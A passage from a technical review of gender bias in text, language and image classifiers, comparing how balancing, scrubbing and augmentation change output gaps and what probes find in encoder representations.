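Orgad's team found a gap-imbalance correlation of 0.70 for scrubbed biographies. With $r = 0.70$ and $\rho = 0.94$, the correlation after balancing could be as low as 0.41. That would be a substantial fall, although smaller than the fall from 0.76 to 0.32 in the four-way comparison. The correlation of 0.94 therefore doesn't establish that balancing had little effect.

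Steed and colleagues also balanced the data in steps by subsampling, from no change to full equality, and plotted the log ratios at each step. They describe the effect as small. The paper has no table of the effect sizes, but its regression provides some numerical evidence.

### The share of women as a predictor

The regression relates each occupation's log ratio to two possible causes:

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{female},y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{male},y}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u_y + \beta_2 \pi_y + \text{controls}$$

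Here $\pi_y$ is the share of women in occupation $y$ in the fine-tuning data, and $u_y$ measures how strongly the encoder associated the occupation with "she" rather than "he" before fine-tuning. The researchers calculated $u_y$ by comparing the probabilities the encoder gave to sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". The controls account for differences between models and between sentence templates.

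Across all pre-trained versions of the model, $\beta_2$ was 0.633 and $\beta_1$ was −0.018, so the share of women in the biographies predicted the gaps far better than the encoder's earlier associations did. An occupation with 10 percentage points more women had a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher.

A good predictor need not be a cause. Women make up about 15% of the surgeons. If the share of women itself produced the gap, raising it to 50% would multiply the surgeons' TPR ratio by

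$$e^{0.633 \times 0.35} \approx 1.25$$

The men's advantage would then fall from a factor of 1.3 to about 1.04. Balancing should therefore have nearly closed the gap for surgeons, but the researchers found that it did not. The share of women may instead be a marker for something that subsampling leaves in the texts, such as differences in how women and men in mostly male occupations describe their work.

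The coefficient $\beta_2$ was 0.485 for the unmodified model and 0.820 for the models trained on balanced data. If $\pi_y$ refers to each balanced dataset, gaps that shrank in proportion to the imbalance would have left the coefficient near 0.485. If it refers to the original data, shrinking gaps would have lowered the coefficient. Under either reading, the increase is evidence against a large reduction in the gaps. It is not conclusive, because the unmodified model's coefficient is estimated from only 28 log ratios. Each ratio enters the regression five times, once for each sentence template, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

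### A comparison with equal amounts of data

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and was trained to reproduce BERT's output. The researchers used 217,197 of the biographies and do not mention scrubbing in their description of the data.

The researchers made two training sets with the same size and mix of occupations. In one, they removed people of the more common gender in each occupation until the genders were equal in number. In the other, they removed people of both genders and kept the original imbalance. This design separates the effect of balance from the effect of less data, which the four-way comparison could not do.

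The average gap between the genders was 0.13 with balanced data and 0.42 with unbalanced data. Both figures are higher than the 0.085 per occupation that Orgad's team measured in an untreated classifier, so the ratio of 0.13 to 0.42 is safer to use than the values themselves. Leteno and colleagues stress that balancing did not close the gap.

They also looked for the part of the encoder responsible. They compared the attention weights and word vectors of models trained on balanced and unbalanced data, layer by layer. The differences were only slightly larger than those between two models trained on the same kind of data, and no layer stood out. The researchers then switched off BERT's attention heads one at a time. These components determine how much each word affects the vectors of the others. For most occupations, all the heads contributed about equally to the bias. For rare occupations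 with a strong gender imbalance, some heads contributed more, but these were different heads each time the researchers fine-tuned the model. Small changes throughout the network can therefore add up to a large reduction in unequal treatment.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Encoder | Pronouns in the text | Effect of subsampling within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa | Yes | Gap-imbalance correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32 |
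| Leteno and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT | Apparently yes | Average gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13 |
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa | No | Little change |
| Baksi and colleagues | BERT | No | Little change |

The choice of encoder cannot explain the disagreement, since each side includes results from both RoBERTa and BERT. The test sets are also an unlikely cause. Orgad's team used test sets with equal numbers of women and men, but this balance barely affects the summed TPR gap of an untreated classifier.

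The choice of measure matters more. A gap between 30% and 40% is a log ratio of −0.29, while a gap between 80% and 90% is −0.12, so the log ratio gives more weight to occupations on which the classifier is less accurate. Both the log ratio and the difference are zero when the rates are equal, so using one instead of the other could change the size of an effect but would probably not hide a large one.

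Training also differed. Orgad's team trained for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005. Steed and colleagues used a tenth of that rate, for three epochs according to their main text or five according to their appendix, so their encoder probably stayed closer to its pre-trained state. But Orgad's team found that subsampling worked even better with a frozen encoder, so balancing can work even when the encoder changes little.

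Scrubbing is the most plausible explanation for why balancing left the gap in place. Balancing works best on pronouns, but scrubbing has already removed them, so balancing can no longer make this large, easy gain. Words such as "midwife" remain, and balancing only weakens their effect.

But if balancing worked only on the pronouns, a classifier trained on balanced text with pronouns should be about as biased as one trained on scrubbed text. In the four-way comparison it was much less biased, with a gap-imbalance correlation of 0.32 against 0.70. Balancing must therefore have weakened some proxies there, and many of the same proxies were present in the scrubbed biographies of Steed and colleagues. Baksi and colleagues reduced the bias by deleting such words, so the proxies in scrubbed text do affect predictions. Why balancing failed to weaken them remains unexplained. Training the same model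 on each of the four combinations of scrubbed or original and balanced or unbalanced biographies, and publishing every occupation's gap, could settle the question.

### A causal diagram of a biography

Schrouff and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another, to work out when balancing should succeed. In the simplest diagram for the biographies, unobserved circumstances influence both gender and occupation. Occupation influences the words that describe the work, and gender influences pronouns and family words. In this case, balancing has the same effect as deleting the arrows from the unobserved circumstances, which makes gender and occupation unrelated and leaves everything else unchanged.

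Some words that describe the work, such as "midwife", can depend on gender as well as occupation. Schrouff and colleagues call such features entangled. Balancing does not remove either dependence, so a gap can remain. Scrubbing removes words that depend on gender alone, so entangled words make up more of the remaining evidence of gender.

The researchers also prove that balancing is not in general the same as deleting the unwanted link from the diagram, because it can create new relationships. As a result, a second remedy may undo the benefits of the first. They tested this with a penalty that discourages predictions from varying with the protected attribute. On their images of digits, they added the penalty to balanced training with mixed results:

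- **Entangled feature:** when the colour strip depended on both the attribute and the label, the penalty greatly improved accuracy for the worst group.
- **Second misleading clue:** when a green cross was also related to the label, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to the level of guessing, probably because the model came to rely on the cross alone.

On product reviews, a medium-strength penalty made accuracy stable across test sets when the training data were unbalanced, but less stable when the data were balanced. Balancing had tied useful content to the protected attribute, so the penalty suppressed that content too.

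Developers rarely know the causal diagram behind real data, but they can sometimes infer what is wrong without it. Schrouff and colleagues tried to do so with the CelebA photographs, where the label is blond hair and most blond people are women. They tested every model on balanced images.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap between genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
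| Balanced | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced, with a pre-trained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Unbalanced, with the penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing halved the gap. Starting from a pre-trained network hardly reduced it further, so poor features were probably not the main cause of the remaining gap. The penalty almost eliminated the gap, but the model then classified only 14.6% of the worst group correctly. In the digit experiments, a second misleading clue had produced the same pattern, so the researchers suspect that another attribute related to hair colour was having the same effect here. The result with the penalty also shows that the gap alone is not enough to judge a classifier.

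### Correlations between combinations of words

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue more generally against trying to remove every misleading correlation from a text dataset. In their example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still label every text correctly by memorising pairs of words, but it then fails on "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

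The same thing can happen after a developer balances the genders. Suppose that half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are women, and that the same number of nurses and surgeons mention their children. If the nurses who mention them are mostly women and the surgeons who mention them are mostly men, neither "she" nor "children" alone is evidence for either occupation, but the two together are evidence for "nurse".

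A developer could also balance pairs of words, but this soon destroys the information that the classifier needs. In the example with four texts, the meaning of each text comes from its pairs of words, so if every pair occurred equally often with both labels, no model could learn which texts are positive. More generally, if the longest text has $n$ words and the developer balances every combination of up to $n$ words, the texts no longer contain any information about the labels. It is an open question whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the misleading correlations and keeps the useful ones.

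Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing all such correlations would be undesirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A perfectly balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning these defaults. The paper recommends giving models more context and letting them abstain when a text is ambiguous.

Schwartz and Stanovsky support their argument with the history of several language benchmarks whose makers filtered out examples that existing models answered easily. Scores on one of these, HellaSWAG, rose from 47% to 93% as models grew. They attribute such gains to models using ever subtler correlations, but better understanding of language would also raise scores, so this evidence is weak.

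Their logical point holds, but it applies only partly to gender. Balancing within labels has a narrower aim than removing every correlation. It also handles combinations of words, as long as each combination has the same link to gender in every occupation. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some misleading correlations and can improve a model. Their argument therefore doesn't count against balancing, only against expecting it to close the gap completely.

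### Predicting when balance matters

Developers cannot use any of these arguments to predict how large a gap will remain after balancing. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count this among the unsolved problems of AI research. Developers can measure a finished model's bias, but no theory lets them calculate which change to the training data would produce a chosen level of bias.

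Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation of why balancing can leave the gap in place in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They propose that a group's share of the training data matters only if the model's vectors for that group differ from its vectors for other people with the same label. If the vectors are alike, examples from either group teach the classifier the same thing.

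They prove one version of this. Take two classification layers that use the same encoder but come from datasets with different shares of the groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two groups' vectors within a label. For either group $a$,

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a - \mathrm{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''|$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$ are the two classifiers' overall accuracies, averaged over the labels. The reasoning is short. Within a label, the groups' vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so under each classifier a group's accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the overall accuracy. Switching classifiers can therefore change the group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ more than it changes the overall figure.

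Alloula and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, images of digits, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments, which they encoded with BERT. For each attribute, they made 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained nine models on each set and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share. The table gives the line's slope as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the share goes from 0% to 100%.

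| Data | Attribute | Whole model trained | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Patient's gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle of the X-ray | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Patient's sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | Whether the comment mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Online comments | Whether it mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
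| Online comments | None (random groups) | 0.8 | −0.1 |

For chest X-rays, a model trained only on men was about as accurate for women as one trained only on women. The distance between the groups' vectors predicted how much accuracy for a group depended on its share of the later training data. It was a better predictor than the group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy for the group, neither of which was reliable. When the researchers trained whole models, the correlation between this distance and sensitivity to a group's share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the measure of distance.

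They also intervened directly, adding a penalty for differences between the groups' vectors during the first stage of training on X-rays. This lowered the distance between the vectors by about 13%, and the average effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the method is useful for testing the hypothesis but not as a remedy.

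The hypothesis fits the conflicting results on biographies. Orgad's team predicted gender from RoBERTa's vectors with 90.7% accuracy for the original texts and 68.8% for scrubbed ones. By the earlier formula for total variation distance, the average distances are therefore at least 0.81 and 0.38. So women and men are probably much further apart in text with pronouns, where balancing had a large effect.

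The theorem does not predict this difference, because a distance of 0.38 allows a group's accuracy to change by 76 points. Alloula and colleagues also varied each group's share of the whole dataset, whereas balancing the biographies changes the link between gender and label. To test the hypothesis on biographies, researchers would need to measure the distance within each occupation and check whether it predicts how much balancing narrows that occupation's gap.

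## What the model's internal representations retain

A classifier can treat women and men more equally even if its encoder still represents gender. Balancing the training data, for example, makes "she" useless as evidence for an occupation, but it doesn't specifically train the encoder to discard the word. To find out what remains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts each person's gender from the encoder's vectors. The encoder stays fixed during this training, so the probe can use only information that the vectors already contain.

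### Why probe accuracy can mislead

A probe's accuracy is the simplest result to report, but with enough examples the probe can memorise details instead of finding a pattern in the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an encoder older than BERT. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict random labels, which had no meaningful relationship to the vectors. Each word kept the same random label wherever it appeared. In ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was still 96.3% for the random labels, compared with 93.7% for the parts of speech. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten probe designs they tried.

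Accuracy also doesn't measure how much training a probe needs. If gender is easy to detect in one encoder's vectors and hard to detect in another's, the two probes may still end up equally accurate after enough examples. Compression accounts for this difference.

### How compression works

In a thought experiment, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors of $n$ biographies. Only the sender knows the people's genders, and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. A uniform code, which treats every label as equally likely, needs $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ possible labels, or one bit for a binary gender label. A probe can make the message shorter. If it gives the correct label a probability of $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for that label. This is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9 but 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1, so confident mistakes make the message longer.

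The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the two build it together:

1. The sender transmits the first portion of the labels with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next portion.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the receiver has every label.

If the portions end at biographies $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total cost in bits is

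$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of biography $j$ and $y_j$ is the person's gender. Compression compares this cost with that of the uniform code:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the probe saved nothing. The next table works through an invented example with 1,000 biographies and two encoders.

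| Portion | Bits per label, encoder A | Total | Bits per label, encoder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | | 260 | | 360 |

The uniform code needs 1,000 bits, so compression is 3.8 for encoder A and 2.8 for encoder B. The two probes perform equally well on the last portion, but encoder A's probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance. In Voita and Titov's experiment, encoding the random labels took 302,000 bits and encoding the parts of speech took 173,000, even though the probe was more accurate on the random labels.

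The size of the first portion of labels limits the compression score. Orgad and colleagues sent the first 2% of labels with the uniform code, so their compression could not exceed 50. Voita and Titov started with 0.1%, which allows compression up to 1,000. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the portions and the probes match.

### Gender in the biography encoders

Orgad and colleagues applied a linear probe to RoBERTa's vectors for the test biographies. The encoders they probed included two with no training on occupations, one with random parameters and one with only the usual pre-training.

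| RoBERTa encoder | Compression of gender |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 5.6 |
| Pre-trained only | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuned on original biographies | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled biographies | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled biographies | 8.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced compression from 10.1 to 4.1, which is below the score for random parameters. An encoder with random parameters still preserves traces of its input words, including pronouns, which a probe can learn to detect. Fine-tuning changes the vectors to separate occupations, which apparently makes gender harder to detect.

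Subsampling reduced output bias more than the other methods, but it left gender about as readable as in the untreated model. The two models' compression scores, 3.6 and 4.1, were not statistically different. Oversampling doubled the compression, possibly because a model that memorises repeated biographies has to keep more personal details, but Orgad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Missing words or a changed encoder

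The score of 1.7 for scrubbing could mean either that the encoder learned to discard gender or that the probe was given vectors of biographies without pronouns, in which case the encoder had no pronouns to encode.

Orgad and colleagues do not specify which text they used, but several details suggest it was scrubbed. They contrast the probe's 68.8% accuracy in the scrubbed condition with 90.7% on "the original, non-scrubbed data". De-Arteaga and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues had both predicted gender from scrubbed biographies with about 68% accuracy, using quite different models. The compression scores for scrubbing also varied very little between runs, with a spread of 0.14, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 for the other fine-tuned encoders. This would make sense if the limit came from the text, which was the same for every encoder.

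If the probe was run on scrubbed text, the scores of 1.7 and 4.1 come from different inputs as well as different encoders. Probing the encoder trained on scrubbed text with ordinary biographies would separate the two effects. Its score might well rise, because De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network, after training on scrubbed text, gave "she" extra attention when the pronouns were restored. The scores for the original, subsampled and oversampled data don't have this problem, because all three keep the pronouns.

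### Retraining the classification layer

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a reduction in bias was stored in the encoder or only in the classification layer. They froze each fine-tuned encoder and replaced its classification layer with a new one trained on the original, unbalanced data. They did this ten times for each encoder and measured the output bias again.

| Data used to fine-tune the encoder | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after | Sum of TPR gaps after |
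|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.48 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.99 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.59 |

Retraining eliminated about five sixths of subsampling's advantage over the untreated classifier on the gap-imbalance correlation, and about 60% of its advantage on the summed TPR gap. The sufficiency score rose from 1.2 to 8.4, close to the untreated classifier's 9.7. (The 8.4 comes from the paper's full results; its summary table has 1.3, apparently by mistake.) The oversampled encoder ended up with larger TPR gaps than the untreated one.

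A simple example shows how the bias can return so easily. Suppose one number in the encoder's vector is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the rest of the vector does not distinguish nurses from surgeons. In the original data, being a woman lowers the log-odds of surgeon over nurse by about 1.8, and being a man raises them by about 2.2. A classification layer trained on these data would give the number a weight of about −2. If each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the best weight would be zero. The encoder is the same in both cases, so a probe would find gender equally easily.

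Orgad and colleagues call the effect of subsampling "primarily cosmetic". That description fits the correlation better than it fits the summed TPR gap. After retraining, the gap was still 13% lower than the untreated classifier's, so some of the improvement was in the encoder.

The result for scrubbing is hard to interpret. Orgad and colleagues write that they retrained the layers on the original data, which could mean either the unscrubbed or the scrubbed biographies. If the biographies included pronouns, the small change would be good evidence that the encoder had learned to ignore them. If they were scrubbed, the new layer had the same training data as the old one, so nothing should have changed. The second explanation is plausible but not established, since the changes after scrubbing were about as small as those for the untreated classifier, whose new layer was trained on the same data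 as its old one.

### Occupation words in coreference resolution

In the coreference experiments, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether an occupation is stereotypically female or male, rather than the gender of a particular person. They hid the pronouns in the WinoBias sentences and gave the probe the encoder's vector for an occupation word, such as "nurse". To prevent the probe from memorising occupations, they added them gradually, so that each new portion of the data contained occupations it had not seen.

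| Training data | Compression | Difference on WinoBias before retraining (F1 points) | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Gender-swapped copy added | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The pre-trained encoder scored 0.96, and an encoder with random parameters scored 0.83. Scores below 1 mean the probe's wrong guesses made the message longer than the uniform code. Fine-tuning made the stereotype easier for the probe to extract in this task, but it made the person's gender harder to extract in the biographies.

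Most of the benefit of gender-swapped augmentation remained after retraining. The difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was still about 40% smaller than in the system trained on unchanged data, compared with 65% smaller before retraining. Augmentation had therefore changed the encoder as well as the layers above it.

Removing names slightly increased compression, and the system trained without names had the largest difference of the four after retraining. Orgad and colleagues conclude that removing names made the encoder more biased. The evidence is limited because they retrained each of ten encoders five times, and repeated runs from one encoder are not independent tests of the training data. Compression also did not predict which of the two best systems would have the smaller difference after retraining. Combining both changes gave slightly higher compression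 than augmentation alone but a smaller difference.

### Whether the classifier uses what the probe finds

A probe shows only that gender can be extracted from the vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared encoders trained on tasks that did or did not require a grammatical property, such as verb tense or whether the subject is singular. The probes performed about equally well in both cases. An encoder can therefore retain information about a property that the rest of the model never uses.

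Orgad and colleagues tested the connection by calculating how much of the variation in output bias could be explained by compression. They included the models trained on all four versions of the biographies and repeated the analysis with DeBERTa.

| Output measure | RoBERTa before retraining | RoBERTa after | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of TPR gaps | 5% | 45% | 0% | 20% |
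| Gap-imbalance correlation | 5% | 30% | 2% | 12% |
| Sum of FPR gaps | 35% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Sufficiency | 20% | 57% | 2% | 25% |

Before retraining, compression barely predicted the TPR gap, since a classification layer trained on balanced data can ignore gender information that the encoder still provides. After retraining, every classification layer had learned from unbalanced data, so differences between the encoders mattered more. The FPR gap is an exception, because the subsampled encoder had the largest summed FPR gap after retraining despite having lower compression than the untreated encoder.

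In coreference resolution, compression explained 82% of the variation in the WinoBias difference before retraining and 71% afterwards. However, the systems formed two clusters, with low compression and low bias in those trained with gender-swapped copies and high values of both in the rest. Two distant clusters can produce a high percentage even if compression doesn't predict bias within either one. A stronger test would check whether compression also predicts bias among models trained on the same data.

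Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of bias, especially when developers have little or no test data. But compression was weakly related to the TPR gaps before retraining, which is a reason not to rely on it for an occupation classifier that is ready for use. A developer can learn more by measuring the TPR gaps directly, and both measurements require gender labels.

Other experiments remove gender information from the model's internal representations to see whether the output changes. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this brought no further benefit after the training data had been balanced, which suggests that a classifier trained on balanced data hardly uses gender. Language models that generate text can give a different result.

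Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, studied three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models continue neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted the female ($F$), male ($M$) and neutral ($N$) continuations for each profession. The profession's bias score is

$$\frac{F - M}{F + M + N}$$

They then calculated a polarisation score, which is high when a model treats some professions as female and others as male. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.44. To test whether the model used its encoded associations, they estimated a gender direction, much as Prost and colleagues had done, and removed it from every word's vector in every layer.

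Polarisation fell to 0.08, which is strong evidence that the model uses this direction when it generates text. But the direction comes from gendered words, so removing it everywhere could also make the model less able to produce any gendered pronoun, and this may explain part of the fall.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also found that the professions whose vectors were most female tended to have the most female continuations. This is consistent with the weak relationship in the biographies because the first finding compares professions within one model, while Orgad and colleagues compared whole classifiers trained on different data. A model can rank nurses and electricians in the same order internally and in its output, even if the strength of the internal association poorly predicts which of two models is more biased.

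### Changes during and after pre-training

Recent studies disagree about whether reducing bias changes the encoder, but they examine different interventions. None of them tests scrubbing or balancing within labels.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured compression in BERT and RoBERTa on the biographies. (Their text defines the ratio the other way up, but higher values in their results still mean that gender is easier to read.) They tested gender-swapped augmentation, stronger dropout, a projection that removes gender from the vectors, and adapters, which are small added components trained on gender-swapped text. Their results for BERT-large show the importance of timing:

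| BERT-large | Compression in the last layer | Gender neutrality score (100 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.1 | 58.7 |
| Gender-swapped augmentation during pre-training | 12.0 | 84.3 |
| Gender-swapped augmentation afterwards | 20.3 | 84.6 |

The neutrality score comes from DiFair, a benchmark of the model's output. Both kinds of augmentation improved the score by the same amount, but only augmentation during pre-training greatly reduced the gender information in the vectors. In BERT-base, extra dropout after pre-training improved the neutrality score from 63.9 to 68.6, while compression rose from 23.5 to 24.6.

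Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned ordinary encoders to predict occupations. Compression fell sharply, often below the level of encoders with random parameters, which agrees with the earlier RoBERTa results. They infer that much of the bias in a fine-tuned classifier may come from its classification layer. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it directly because they did not measure TPR gaps or replace the layer.

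Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) reported the more neutral vectors in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*. They compared ordinary BERT-large with a version trained with gender-swapped augmentation, after fine-tuning both to shortlist job candidates. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for "male" or "female" and the vector for a job, rather than using a probe. Cosine similarity is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. They compared the two sets of similarities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones.

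The statistic fell from 0.52 to 0.16 for "plumber" and from 0.26 to 0.13 for "HR". These drops fit Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's result for augmentation during pre-training, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. But in a test with 40 pairs of artificial sentences about a wider range of jobs, the differences between female and male terms were not statistically significant even before the intervention.

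The measure also gave an odd result for the unmodified model: the vector for "plumber" was more similar to "female" than to "male", the opposite of the stereotype. Even when the two similarities are equal, a probe may still detect gender by using other directions in the vectors. Orgad and colleagues had tested another measure based on cosine similarity, called CEAT, which compares words for career and family with male and female names. It explained less than 10% of the variation in every measure of RoBERTa's output bias on the biographies.

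Nizhnichenkov and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, a version that Meta trained further with human feedback. When the gender term and the occupation were in the same sentence, the statistic fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for mostly female occupations and from 0.22 to 0.17 for mostly male ones. When the gender term was in an earlier sentence, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08 for mostly female occupations. The two models differ in much more than their treatment of gender, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reducing bias.

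### Associations that remain in language models

Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more than 12,000 examples from five datasets for measuring or reducing bias, including WinoBias. In Llama, the bias score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The spread of the professions along the gender direction shrank only slightly and remained larger than the spread along random directions.

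Polarisation returned to 0.39 when the fine-tuned model was told to describe people as was typical in the 1950s, and removing the gender direction reduced it to 0.11. This shows that the model still has the associations and can use them. It is weaker evidence of bias in normal use, because the model was following instructions when it described 1950s gender roles.

The tests with ordinary requests are more informative. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when the model wrote short reading texts for English learners, but did not reduce it when the model wrote bedtime stories about the same professions. An intervention can therefore work on the kind of text used to test it and fail on another, even when no one tries to provoke the model.

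Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the stereotypes in the vectors of BERT, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat with those in the models' output. The match was closest in Llama 2 Chat, with a correlation of 0.55. If training with human feedback had simply hidden the associations, Llama 2 Chat's output should have matched its vectors less closely than Llama 2's output matched its own. The researchers did not apply an intervention of their own, so the result is only weak evidence about what any particular method removes.

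Models that process both images and text can even give outputs that contradict their internal associations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested existing models on images of people whose gender was unclear. Some models' vectors associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but the models answered "male" when they had to choose. The study attributes the mismatch to alignment training, which teaches a model to give more acceptable answers, but leaves open why the default is male. This default is also a bias, and the internal associations alone would have been a poor guide to it.

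### When the encoder is reused

Retained gender information matters most when the classification layer that didn't rely on it is replaced. Orgad and colleagues warn that a developer might take an encoder from a classifier that seems unbiased and use it for another task. Their retraining test also reuses the encoder, but for the same task, with a new layer trained on unbalanced data. The developer can prevent much of the problem by balancing the new layer's training data too. Even with RoBERTa's pre-trained encoder, whose compression was 10.1, subsampling the data for the classification layer produced a gap-imbalance correlation of only 0.16.

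Many search systems compare vectors directly, without a classification layer that could give gender information a weight of zero. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give the example of a system that finds résumés for a job. Suppose the system ranks résumés by the dot product of their vectors with the job advertisement's vector. If one number in a résumé's vector is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the corresponding number for the advertisement is 0.2, women score 0.4 higher than otherwise identical men. The study of vision-language models raises the same concern about image search, content ranking and automated screening.

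Removing all gender information would not suit every use, since a coreference system must distinguish "she" from "he" to link a pronoun to the right person. Removing it also would not guarantee equal treatment on a new task. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation of people can guarantee equalized odds, meaning equal true and false positive rates across groups, for arbitrary tasks. Demographic parity is achievable if the designer knows which population the representation will describe, because it does not depend on the true labels.

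A classifier can have a large TPR gap even when a probe can't recover gender from its representations. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an encoder gives vector A to half the women and half the men, and vector B to everyone else. A probe could predict gender no better than chance, so compression would be about 1. Now suppose that, in a new hiring task, 80% of the qualified women but only 20% of the qualified men have vector A. A classifier that accepts everyone with vector A would accept women and men at the same overall rate, but its TPR would be 80% for women and 20% for men, a gap of 60 points.

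## Balancing and masking in image and speech classifiers

In photographs and voice recordings, signs of gender are spread across a person's face, clothes, posture and voice, and often the surroundings, so a developer can't delete them the way they can delete pronouns from text. A developer can still balance the training examples, or cover the person in each photograph, which is the nearest visual equivalent of scrubbing.

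### Balancing photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested both remedies on two collections of photographs of people. In COCO, the classifier identifies which of 80 kinds of object appear in a picture. In imSitu, it identifies one activity, such as cooking. They took gender labels from the captions and descriptions that came with the pictures. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs.

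They measured leakage instead of TPR gaps. Dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is how often a second model, called the attacker, correctly predicts a person's gender from the true labels alone. If most pictures of plates show women, for example, the label "plate" helps the attacker predict gender. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is how often an attacker is correct when given the classifier's predictions instead. Both tests use equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

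When the true labels leak gender, accurate predictions must leak it too. To isolate the excess, Wang and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they matched the classifier's F1 score, $a$, and then subtracted the leakage of these damaged labels:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

They call $\Delta$ bias amplification. A positive value means the predictions reveal more about gender than they would if the classifier's mistakes were random.

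The researchers then subsampled the training pictures so that each label occurred about equally often with women and men. In the table, mAP (mean average precision) measures how well the classifier ranks pictures that have a label above those that don't, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification (points) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
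| COCO, unchanged | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 48.2 |
| imSitu, unchanged | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 41.0 |
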